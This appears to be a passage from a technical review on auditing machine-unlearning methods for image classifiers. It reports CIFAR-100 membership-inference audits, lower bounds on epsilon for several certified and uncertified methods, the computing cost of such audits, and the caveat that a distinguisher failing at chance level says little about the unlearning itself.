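In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images. In each run, they train a model on the retain set plus a random half of these images, then unlearn that half. They use the model's confidence to guess which images were in that half, guessing for 3,000 images and abstaining on the rest. They use fifty earlier runs to estimate what confidence to expect for each image if it was unlearned and if it was never trained on.

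The audit doesn't need a retrained model. If two unlearned models are each within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so the auditor bounds the difference between unlearned models and divides by two.

Further training on the retain set gave a lower bound of 81.5, and gradient ascent gave 79.5. The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method that combines a Newton update with noise and whose proof covers only convex losses. Two methods whose proofs cover deep networks had bounds near zero or very small.

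Despite this contrast, the small bounds still need to be checked with the earlier controls. The first method, model clipping, shrinks the weight vector to a length of around 0.2 and then trains on the retain set, so it comes close to retraining from scratch. The second, rewind-to-delete, required a form of training that left the original model with about 4% accuracy on 100 classes. That model would probably fail Khan and colleagues' first condition, since it can't have memorised much.

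A model damaged by random noise also passes the audit. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues increased the noise in the Newton method tenfold, the bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, while test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

The large bounds assume $\delta=0$, but the certified methods' guarantees allow a small positive $\delta$, and Gaussian noise can't satisfy a guarantee with $\delta=0$. A bound of 142.5 is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but it doesn't formally contradict an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ claim.

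On convex problems, Sarmasarkar and colleagues could audit the weights directly. They fitted normal distributions to the weights of unlearned and reference models, then guessed which distribution a new weight came from. For a model with one weight and a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 10, the audit gave a lower bound of 2.5. For logistic regression, the lower bound was zero. The noise is set by the theoretical maximum gap between the weights, and the actual gap was only about 0.00003 of that maximum, so the zero is probably due to far more noise than the data required rather than a weak auditor.

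### The cost, and what a failed distinguisher leaves open

Brimhall and colleagues' game needs a fresh control network for every trial, so 128 trials require 128 retrained models for each forget-set size, although several unlearning methods can share them. The swap test needs as few as two data splits, plus the extra networks that some attacks train. The audit replaces retrained models with repeated training and unlearning, which took 45 to 60 minutes per cycle. Auditing an uncertified method took 60 cycles. For model clipping, the auditor divided the images into six batches and calibrated all 20 ways of choosing three, which required 1,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. Done separately on one graphics card, these runs would take five to seven weeks.

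Chance-level guessing shows only that one procedure failed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried guessing batch by batch on a version of model clipping with too little noise for its guarantee, and found a bound of at most 0.11 right after the first unlearning step. They attribute this to overlapping confidence scores, and for such methods they use a predictor that considers all the batches together. In Tu and colleagues' work, the original model scored 0.587 with no unlearning, partly because current attacks are weak. Before counting a failed distinguisher in a method's favour, a tester should therefore run it on the original model, because if it fails there too, the result provides no information about the unlearning.
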